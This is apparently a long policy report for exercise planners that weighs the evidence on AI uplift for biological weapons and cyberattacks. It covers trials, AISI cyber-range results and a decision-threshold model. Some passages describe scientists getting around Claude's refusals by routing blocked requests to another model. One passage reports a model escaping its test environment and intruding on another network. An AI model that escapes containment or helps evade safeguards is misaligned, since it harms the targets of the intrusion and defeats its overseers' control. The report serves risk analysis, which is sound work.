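The effect is much easier to see in tasks done on a computer. The company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio gave 57 beginners eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with or without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers was about 3.4 times as high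 with AI, which is still a large gain.

On one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with AI scored 28%, beginners without it scored 5%, and expert virologists scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time, so this does not show that AI makes a beginner as capable as a virologist. On most of the tests, the models also scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so many participants evidently received good advice and did not follow it.

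The design has weaknesses. Ten people answered all the short questions, switching between having AI and not having it, and some participants already had experience testing models or writing prompts. Still, a gap this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

AI made no difference on a long virology design problem, where beginners scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, much of AI's uplift on such problems comes from finding the right source, and an attacker who already has that source would gain less from AI.

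Other trials ask people to write a plan for a biological attack, which experts then grade. In 2024, RAND reported no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot, and OpenAI reported small but statistically insignificant gains for biology experts and students using GPT-4. FP Analytics based its view that chatbots offered limited help on this early research. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

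Anthropic's trials in 2025 had different results. Participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer mistakes that would have caused the plan to fail. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the gain as 2.53 times. ("CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) This is a ratio of scores, and a plan that scores far higher can still fail at one essential step.

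Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning trial for Amazon, with 527 non-experts, 139 of whom worked on a biological scenario. They found no material uplift in biology, and only the radiological scenario, out of four weapon types, met their test for it. Yet graders rated the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the biology plans that people wrote or revised with it.

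The two companies tested different models and judged the results by different criteria. Amazon required a gain to be statistically significant and to cover at least a tenth of the marking scale. The gain also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to improve an existing plan. Under this rule, a model that greatly helped people starting from scratch but did little for those who already had a plan would show "no material uplift". An exercise that quotes either company's result without its criteria could lead players to overestimate or underestimate the uplift.

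The choice of comparison group can also change the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small planning trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with another AI model, Kimi K3. As with FlowGPT and its free competitor, Beam could show no benefit over Kimi K3 even if both models helped attackers a great deal.

### Is hands-on skill a barrier?

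A common explanation for why people who answer many more questions correctly do only a little better in a laboratory is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If biology depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a model can answer every textbook question correctly and a beginner using it may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

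Some evidence from the trials supports this. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people need to watch a technique more than read about it. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, ChatGPT repeatedly told people to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge is overrated. In a 2025 paper for RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they point to people who managed difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also argue that much of the supposedly unwritten skill can be written down, and that models can supply it. The cases show that determined amateurs sometimes succeed, but not how often, because amateurs who fail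 are much less likely to become famous. Making explosives is also different from making viruses, so the Norwegian case is only indirect evidence about biological weapons.

Active Site's control group may provide the best evidence for their side. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, but 42 of 76 beginners managed it with only the internet. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its eight-person pilot.

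Both groups did much worse at assembling DNA. The AI users' difficulty was partly in working out which fragments and materials they needed, and the models often gave them wrong ones. Such problems are likely to shrink as models improve. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on three computer-based tasks, including designing DNA fragments and writing code for laboratory robots. In a follow-up experiment, a robot running code written by a version of o4-mini assembled DNA correctly. Active Site's participants could also use o4-mini, but most of these beginners did worse through a chat window than the model did with a robot and a well-defined task.

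The tacit-knowledge explanation therefore seems too simple. A lack of hands-on skill does seem to hold beginners back, but so did bad advice and their inability to recognise it. Someone using a robot must still own one, and needs the skill to set it up and notice when it goes wrong. The low success rate for producing the virus, even with AI, suggests that long procedures remain hard for beginners, whatever the reason.

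### Are beginners the right people to test?

Much of the worry about AI and biology concerns beginners, because there are so many of them. But someone with a degree in biology might need much less help to become dangerous than a beginner would.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the relevant field would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. This is plausible but largely a prediction. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. In Active Site's trial, earlier biology experience did not noticeably change how much AI helped with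 growing cells, but this was a weak test because all the participants were close to being beginners.

One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says the trial directly addressed only one threat, that AI could let novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials with expert teams would be substantially harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research itself would need closer supervision.

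The gap matters for the exercises because the attackers in both Munich scenarios included trained scientists. A null result with undergraduates and a beginner's higher exam score are therefore both weak evidence about whether either scenario is plausible.

### How well do results from mid-2025 describe late 2026?

By METR's count, four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, so the trial was partly out of date before it ended. The participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) included Claude Sonnet 4, another model in the trial, in its "weakest class of models".

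Anthropic's assessment has changed over the same period. It says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it no longer gives that assurance for its current models. It had already said in 2025 that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic technical background.

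By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give beginners significant help in making known biological or chemical weapons, according to an outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. It had moved on to testing whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic uses the classification as a precaution when choosing safeguards, and did not base it on a trial in which beginners did the work. The reviewers want Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and to let outsiders assess the risk independently.

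Models can now also act as agents that carry out long tasks and operate other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that developers miss when they test each alone. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund Active Site's trial. Participants in that trial mostly had a chatbot and a browser.

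For these reasons, a repeat with late-2026 models would probably find more uplift than the original did, though how much more is a guess. Two newer trials, Amazon's in July 2026 and Reflection's in November, tested written plans, although Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. The METR author suggests running large trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a good set of exam questions, and a team able to run it was scarcer than the money.

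A trial may also understate the danger because it measures what people manage to do with a model, and many participants were still learning. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. A METR author mentions this cautiously, since nobody yet knows whether more photographs would have helped. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

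On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for biological research that could support a weapons programme. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

- *Chikungunya virus.* Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposal was for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, at a military research institute. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.
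- *Bird flu.* A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. The filters kept the work on older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.
- *Orthopoxviruses*, the family that includes smallpox. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
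- *Venoms.* A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software for optimising them. The stated goal was new medicines, but some of the molecules could also cause paralysis.
- *Toxins.* A researcher in a national programme used Claude to redesign toxins on a computer, and told it to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

These cases show that trained scientists working on potentially dangerous biology want American AI models badly enough to get around the controls. The Opus 5 case also shows that a recent model can do a substantial piece of a researcher's office work very quickly.

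These cases are much weaker evidence about weapons. The same research could lead to vaccines or medicines, and the cases, like other misuse reports, have no control group. A laboratory that can handle live viruses could presumably write its own grant application without AI, though more slowly. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

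Vague instructions and disguised accounts are suspicious, but scientists in a blocked country have to disguise their accounts whatever they are working on. The military institute and the deliberately obscured toxins are more worrying. Outsiders can't weigh these details properly without knowing who was involved. Anthropic has a good reason for withholding the names, as publishing them could put people at risk, but readers therefore have to rely on the company's judgement.

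The news coverage made somewhat stronger claims than the report. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) referred to "bad actors" and to research that could have led to biological weapons. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), is stronger still, even with the word "possible". Both headlines use the word "blocked", which is only partly accurate, because the venom and toxin work went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days of the ban.

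Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help, but it considers them a reason to give the most capable biological models only to verified users. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times much the same. Accepting that advice does not require believing that any of the five was building a weapon.

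### Which of the five claims holds for biology

The evidence that AI models have relevant knowledge is strong. Models beat specialists on several demanding tests, and anyone with access to the tests can repeat the tasks.

How much AI helps depends on the task. Beginners answer questions far better with AI, and with at least one model they wrote much better plans. In 2025, AI probably helped them a little with the intermediate steps of laboratory work. Late-2026 models probably help more, but measuring this would require a trial.

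There is no good evidence that AI helps people complete a biological weapon. Four beginners with AI finished the core tasks in Active Site's trial, but so did five without it, and the tasks were a harmless, simplified part of what a weapon would require. The trials offer almost no evidence about trained people.

Scientists have used AI for research that could also serve a biological weapons programme, but Anthropic's cases do not show anyone using AI to make such a weapon.

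*Dependence* has no support, because none of the five cases shows a scientist who would have failed without Claude. The chikungunya platform had a substitute ready for the requests that Claude refused.

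## Does AI help people carry out cyberattacks?

Tests on practice networks have settled most of the argument about what models can do in cyberattacks. The best models of late 2026 can take over a fairly well protected practice network by themselves for less than $200, and attackers already use AI against real targets. Experts now disagree mainly about how many attacks would have failed or never happened without AI.

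### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

In April 2026, AISI used a practice network called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak defences. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

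Mythos Preview started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement alone could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least this favourable to the newer one about 18% of the time. But the newer version also solved a second network, which no model had done before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim about what "Mythos Preview" can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version.

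AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no planted way in, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

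| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time (0.78 to the power of 12 is about 0.05). Active Site's laboratory trial was much larger, but its results were far less conclusive.

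The security company Irregular also found a large improvement in tests using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% for GPT-6 Astra on challenges labelled "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High" rather than "Critical" for cyber capability. Neither model solved any challenges labelled "Elite".

### What the test network left out

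AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network's machines ran automatic protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

A setup error probably matters more than any of these. It gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they could skip much of the work of getting in from outside, although they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

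AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve them. This is a reasonable description of the models' ability on this network, but the success rate against a real company could be lower, since the company might notice the attack and shut it down.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, gave a roughly accurate assessment of what the test showed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security the NCSC commonly finds there.

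### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Attackers often get into a system through a vulnerability, a flaw in its software. They have to find a vulnerability, or learn of one already found, and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a large improvement in both finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation, found good support for only one of these two improvements.

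Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had said it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes that claim partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests so easy for both models that both scored close to the maximum.

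The recent rise in recorded software flaws may not be due only to the newer model's abilities. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software with the model. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, and nobody ran that comparison.

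One of the few hard tests came from the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Other AI tools had already searched curl's code when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were very good at finding flaws. It might also mean that curl had few flaws left to find. Curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, so the result is weak evidence for either explanation.

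Later discoveries fit Epoch AI's view fairly well. According to the newsletter article *Examine Your Assumptions*, a startup's AI agent found 21 previously unknown flaws in the video software FFmpeg in June for about $1,000. Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in the same software for roughly ten times as much. The searches were not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that finding old flaws didn't require the most restricted model.

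### From a model's success to a person's uplift

As Help Net Security notes, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. When a model can do the whole job, though, a test of the model alone still gives a rough lower limit on uplift. Suppose that:

- q is the model's chance of success by itself;
- s is the chance that the person can get the model without working safeguards and set it running;
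- p is the person's chance of success without it.

If the person starts the model and then leaves it alone, the chance of success with AI is at least s × q. Therefore:

uplift ≥ s × q − p

For a beginner who could never break into a network like Zero Energy alone, p is zero. If s is 50%, an invented figure, and q is 78%, the uplift on that network is at least 39 percentage points. For a professional team that would succeed 90% of the time anyway, the formula gives a negative minimum, which is uninformative. AI might still save such a team a good deal of time and money.

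Biology has no such shortcut, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. Even in cybersecurity, the limit depends on q and s. q would be lower against a company with an alert security team, and safeguards are meant to keep s low. In a passage Mathur quotes, AISI lists safeguards, monitoring, the need for initial access and the risk of detection as barriers between a test result and a real attack.

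The safeguards may be the least durable of these barriers. Haigh cites AISI findings that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and expects models comparable to Astra to be freely available during 2027. The lag was six to ten months in 2025. But when AISI reported an earlier narrowing of the gap, it warned that the trend did not show whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps, so the 2027 date is a forecast.

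### A constant share of a doubled total

One place to look for signs that AI is making real attacks more common is the public catalogue of software flaws, where each entry has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 new entries in all of 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 by 14 November. The security company VulnCheck, whose count for 2026 is slightly higher, attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. It also finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

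A stable share sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the totals:

- 2025: 0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 674 exploited flaws
- 2026, to 14 November: 0.014 × 97,664 ≈ 1,367 exploited flaws

If attackers had exploited only as many flaws as in 2025, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. A constant share therefore implies that the number of exploited flaws doubled in less than a year. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2026, which is very close to this estimate. Some may be older flaws that attackers only recently began to use.

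Google also found an increase, but a smaller one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly average therefore rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, a sixth of VulnCheck's share, so the two organisations count differently. An inject that quotes either percentage should attribute it to Google or VulnCheck.

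Most of the increase Google counted came from flaws that were already public. Zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose only from 8 a month to 11. August 2026 had 22, and without it the year's average would be about 9.4, only slightly more than in 2025. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that counts this small can change with software companies' publishing schedules or a burst of activity by one group of attackers. ITPro also describes the overall growth as almost 100%, but its figures, a rise from 10.5 to 18 a month, give 71%.

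These numbers are totals of exploited flaws, not attacks. A flaw that someone used once adds as much to the total as a flaw that criminals used against ten thousand companies. If the total doubles, the number of attacks could have doubled, grown far more, or stayed the same but spread over more flaws.

It is also unclear from the numbers whether attackers used AI. Google considers it possible that AI helps them turn public information about a flaw into a working attack. But attackers also have more published flaws to choose from because researchers are using AI to find them. For example, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. One group exploited it within four days of publication, and five more did so within a week. Those attackers may not have used AI, in which case AI led to more attacks without giving the attackers uplift in the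 usual sense.

### AI in real attacks

Investigators have better evidence that attackers use AI than that they need it. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) attributes the rise to attackers taking software that security testers wrote to let AI models operate ordinary hacking tools, and combining it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

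The NCSC says the weaknesses involved are not new and the tools offer "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. In the same post, it also describes "an uplift in capability", because the software works faster than people, searches exhaustively and costs little to run.

The two statements are compatible, because the number of successful attacks depends on how many the attackers attempt:

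successful attacks = attempts × chance of success per attempt

Suppose a gang has time to attack 100 companies a year and succeeds against 5% of them, for a total of five victims. With AI, it attacks 1,000 companies at the same success rate and has 50 victims. Uplift measured as a difference in success rates is zero, but the harm is ten times as great. An uplift study that gave each participant a single target would not detect this increase. To detect it, a study would have to measure how many targets each participant could attack in a fixed time or on a fixed budget.

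Individual cases are harder to interpret. On 27 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services, and later confirmed a cyberattack. Three days after the first announcement, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Within a week, CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* had dropped the qualification and called the attack "AI-enabled". The government has not named the tools, and IBTimes UK cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. "Enabled" has the same ambiguity here as in the confirmed version of the Larch inject.

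Other cases involve foreign states. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of a large espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. It also mentions August 2026 attacks on several government bodies in an Asian country and attributes them to Chinese actors with autonomous tools, though it hedges with "suspected" and "reportedly". Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, uses these cases to argue for faster spending on AI for attack and defence.

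In Booz Allen's third case, which the consultancy calls the Hugging Face incident, an AI model escaped from its test environment in July and broke into another organisation's working network. The incident shows that a model can complete an intrusion outside a practice network, but it is not evidence of uplift, because no human attacker was using the model.

According to *Examine Your Assumptions*, in May Google documented the first confirmed attack using a zero-day exploit written by AI. The code's invented severity score and textbook-style comments revealed that AI had written it. A more careful attacker would have deleted both, so looking for such signs misses an unknown number of cases.

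The same article cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that AI-enabled operations rose by 89% in a year. This figure would rise even with no increase in attacks if existing criminals started using AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one firm has found 8,105 machines running Artex-like software, but legitimate testers use it too.

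The total number of serious attacks may eventually be more informative. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. That period ended just before the rise the NCSC now describes, so the next annual figure will be a better test, though causes other than AI could also change it.

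### Do defenders gain as much?

Software companies and security researchers have the same models as attackers, and often get them first. Most of the extra flaws recorded in 2026 came to light because someone wanted them fixed. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The 1% exploitation rate in that headline is slightly below the 1.4% rate for all flaws, even though, by Google's count, flaws found by AI are about twice as likely as others to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Defenders may be fixing many of the flaws AI finds before anyone can use them.

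In August, one team used an OpenAI model to find two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. The flaws had been there for more than a decade. Another team found them independently days later with a Google model, and the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes. This case supports both sides of the argument. Defenders found the flaws first, but if two teams could find them within days of each other, attackers could probably have found them too.

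The main reply is that finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone writes a fix and everyone affected installs it. AI has made finding flaws much easier than writing or installing fixes. The maintainer of curl closed its reward scheme for reporting flaws in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming a small team. Meanwhile, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, by VulnCheck's count. A hospital that takes 100 days to install a fix would have finished before the median first exploitation in 2025, but after it in the first half of 2026.

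David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC thinks such defences will eventually be the best answer. It also believes that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen so far, and that today's AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect.

Whether AI favours attackers therefore depends heavily on who is defending. A large software company that can search its own code and update its products quickly may well be safer than before. A local authority with old systems and two overworked technicians is probably in more danger, because attackers can now easily find weaknesses they once overlooked. A single verdict for all defenders would hide this difference, which matters in an exercise where the players have to decide whom to warn.

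### Cyber and biology compared

The five claims from the start of the report show how far apart the two fields are at the end of 2026.

| Claim | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Strong evidence: models beat specialists on several demanding tests | Strong evidence: models find and exploit flaws in real software |
| Improvement | Large for answering questions; probably small for laboratory work in 2025 and uncertain since | Very likely large for beginners where a model can do the whole job; for experts, probably mostly speed and cost |
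| Completion | No good evidence | Shown on a hardened practice network without active defenders; likely for some real networks |
| Use | Scientists have used AI for research that could also serve a weapons programme, but no known case of a weapon | Well documented in several countries |
| Dependence | No support | Rarely shown; most known attacks exploit familiar weaknesses |

An organiser who writes "criminals used an AI model to break into a company with poor security" invents the names and dates but describes something that already happens. Writing "extremists used an AI model to make a pandemic virus" assumes both completion and use, and nobody has shown either for a biological weapon. Players will learn something roughly accurate about AI from the first scenario, but from the second they will learn a guess as if it were fact.

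A cyber inject can still go beyond the evidence by having the model defeat an alert security team every time, which AISI has not tested, or by stating that the attack would have failed without AI. The NCSC's account suggests that many recent attacks would have succeeded anyway. It is more defensible to say that the attackers would not have bothered with this target if each attempt had taken a week's work. That claim is about whether an attack takes place at all, not whether it depends on AI to succeed, and it fits the evidence on speed and cost better.

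Cyber injects can also understate the danger because they go out of date quickly. An organiser who relied on AISI's April results would have described a model that sometimes takes over a small, weakly defended network. By the time the players met in December, two models were taking over a hardened network in every completed run. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

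## When should doubt about a capability change the decision?

Players who know the evidence on biological weapons will be unsure whether a model would help an attacker, but they still have to decide what to do. Doctors are often in the same position. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains, a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. How sure players need to be before halting a model likewise depends on how much harm the halt would prevent and what would be lost by it.

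### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the model gives attackers real uplift, D the expected harm that a halt would avert if it does, and C the cost of the halt, which the company and its users pay whether or not the model is dangerous. On average a halt averts p × D, so halting is better when:

p × D > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ D

The action threshold is therefore C/D. If halting would cause a greater loss than it could ever prevent, the threshold is above 1 and no amount of evidence justifies halting.

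Two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, introduced the idea in 1975 and extended it to medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If B is the D − C gained by halting a dangerous model and H is the C lost by halting a harmless one, the formula becomes C/D.

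Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies an equivalent rule to the release of AI models. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay should allow the release only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 1%.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company is considering whether to halt a model for a year because it might help someone start an epidemic. The figures are hypothetical:

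- The epidemic would do $1 trillion of harm.
- If the model gives real uplift, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of such an attack that year.
- A halt would remove 60% of that addition. The rest would remain because some attackers would use other models.
- The halt would cost $1 billion.

If the model's uplift is real, it adds $5 billion of expected harm (0.005 × $1 trillion). The halt averts 60% of this, so D is $3 billion and the threshold is one third.

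Published estimates give some idea of how realistic this is. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that AI with certain strong capabilities would raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, a rise of 0.5 percentage points, as in the example. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had several hypothetical capabilities.

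The invented harm may be too low. Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. If a halt cost $1 billion and averted 60% of this harm, the threshold would be below 2%. But the $100 billion estimate assumes AI that lets an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and Active Site's trial found nothing like that with mid-2025 models. Righetti's 90% interval for annual deaths with such AI is also very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000, so a threshold based on these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

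Laboratory results do not carry over directly to the chance of an attack. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

### What certainty hides

If an inject states the uplift as fact, p is 1. The halt averts $3 billion for $1 billion, and the players should halt.

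That is the right decision within the story, but organisers learn very little from it. A player who would halt at a probability of 5% and a player who would wait for 95% make the same choice when p is 1. Outside the exercise, they would disagree about nearly every disputed model. (Whether real decision-makers follow the formula at all is a question for experiments.)

Players can be certain that a model provides uplift without knowing how much. Djulbegovic and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, that once the diagnosis is certain, the doctor should ask how likely a bad outcome is without treatment. In the example, a halt is worth its cost only if the uplift adds more than about 0.17 percentage points to the chance of an attack ($1 billion ÷ 60% of $1 trillion). Players can't judge whether it does from an inject that states only that the model "enables" attacks.

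The decision also depends on which claim the inject confirms. Suppose it confirms that the model has the necessary knowledge, and the players put the chance that this knowledge would help a real attacker at 0.3. The halt then averts an average of 0.3 × $3 billion = $0.9 billion, which is less than it costs, so the players should not halt. Players who think the inject confirms uplift will count the full $3 billion and halt. This disagreement is realistic for biology, where the evidence of knowledge is much stronger than the evidence of practical help.

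### What a test is worth

At p = 0.2 a halt averts $0.6 billion on average, less than the $1 billion cost, so without further evidence the company should leave the model available. A perfect test would have a 20% chance of revealing real uplift, in which case the company would halt and be $2 billion better off ($3 billion averted minus the $1 billion cost). Otherwise it would leave the model available, as it would have done without the test. The test is therefore worth 0.2 × $2 billion = $0.4 billion.

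Perfect information is worth most at the threshold, about $0.67 billion here. Above the threshold, its value comes from avoiding a needless halt and falls steadily as p rises, reaching zero at p = 1, where the players already know the answer. An inject that confirms the capability therefore removes the reason to commission tests. Players who then request none are behaving sensibly, and an after-action report should not conclude that they undervalue testing.

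Real tests are imperfect but can still be worth a lot. Take Active Site's trial, with its 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose, generously, that such a doubling is the "real uplift" in the example. At p = 0.2:

- the chance of a correct alarm is 0.2 × 0.36 = 7.2%, and the resulting halt gains $2 billion;
- the chance of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, and the resulting halt loses $1 billion.

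The trial is worth $144 million − $40 million = $104 million, about 55 times the $1.9 million it cost.

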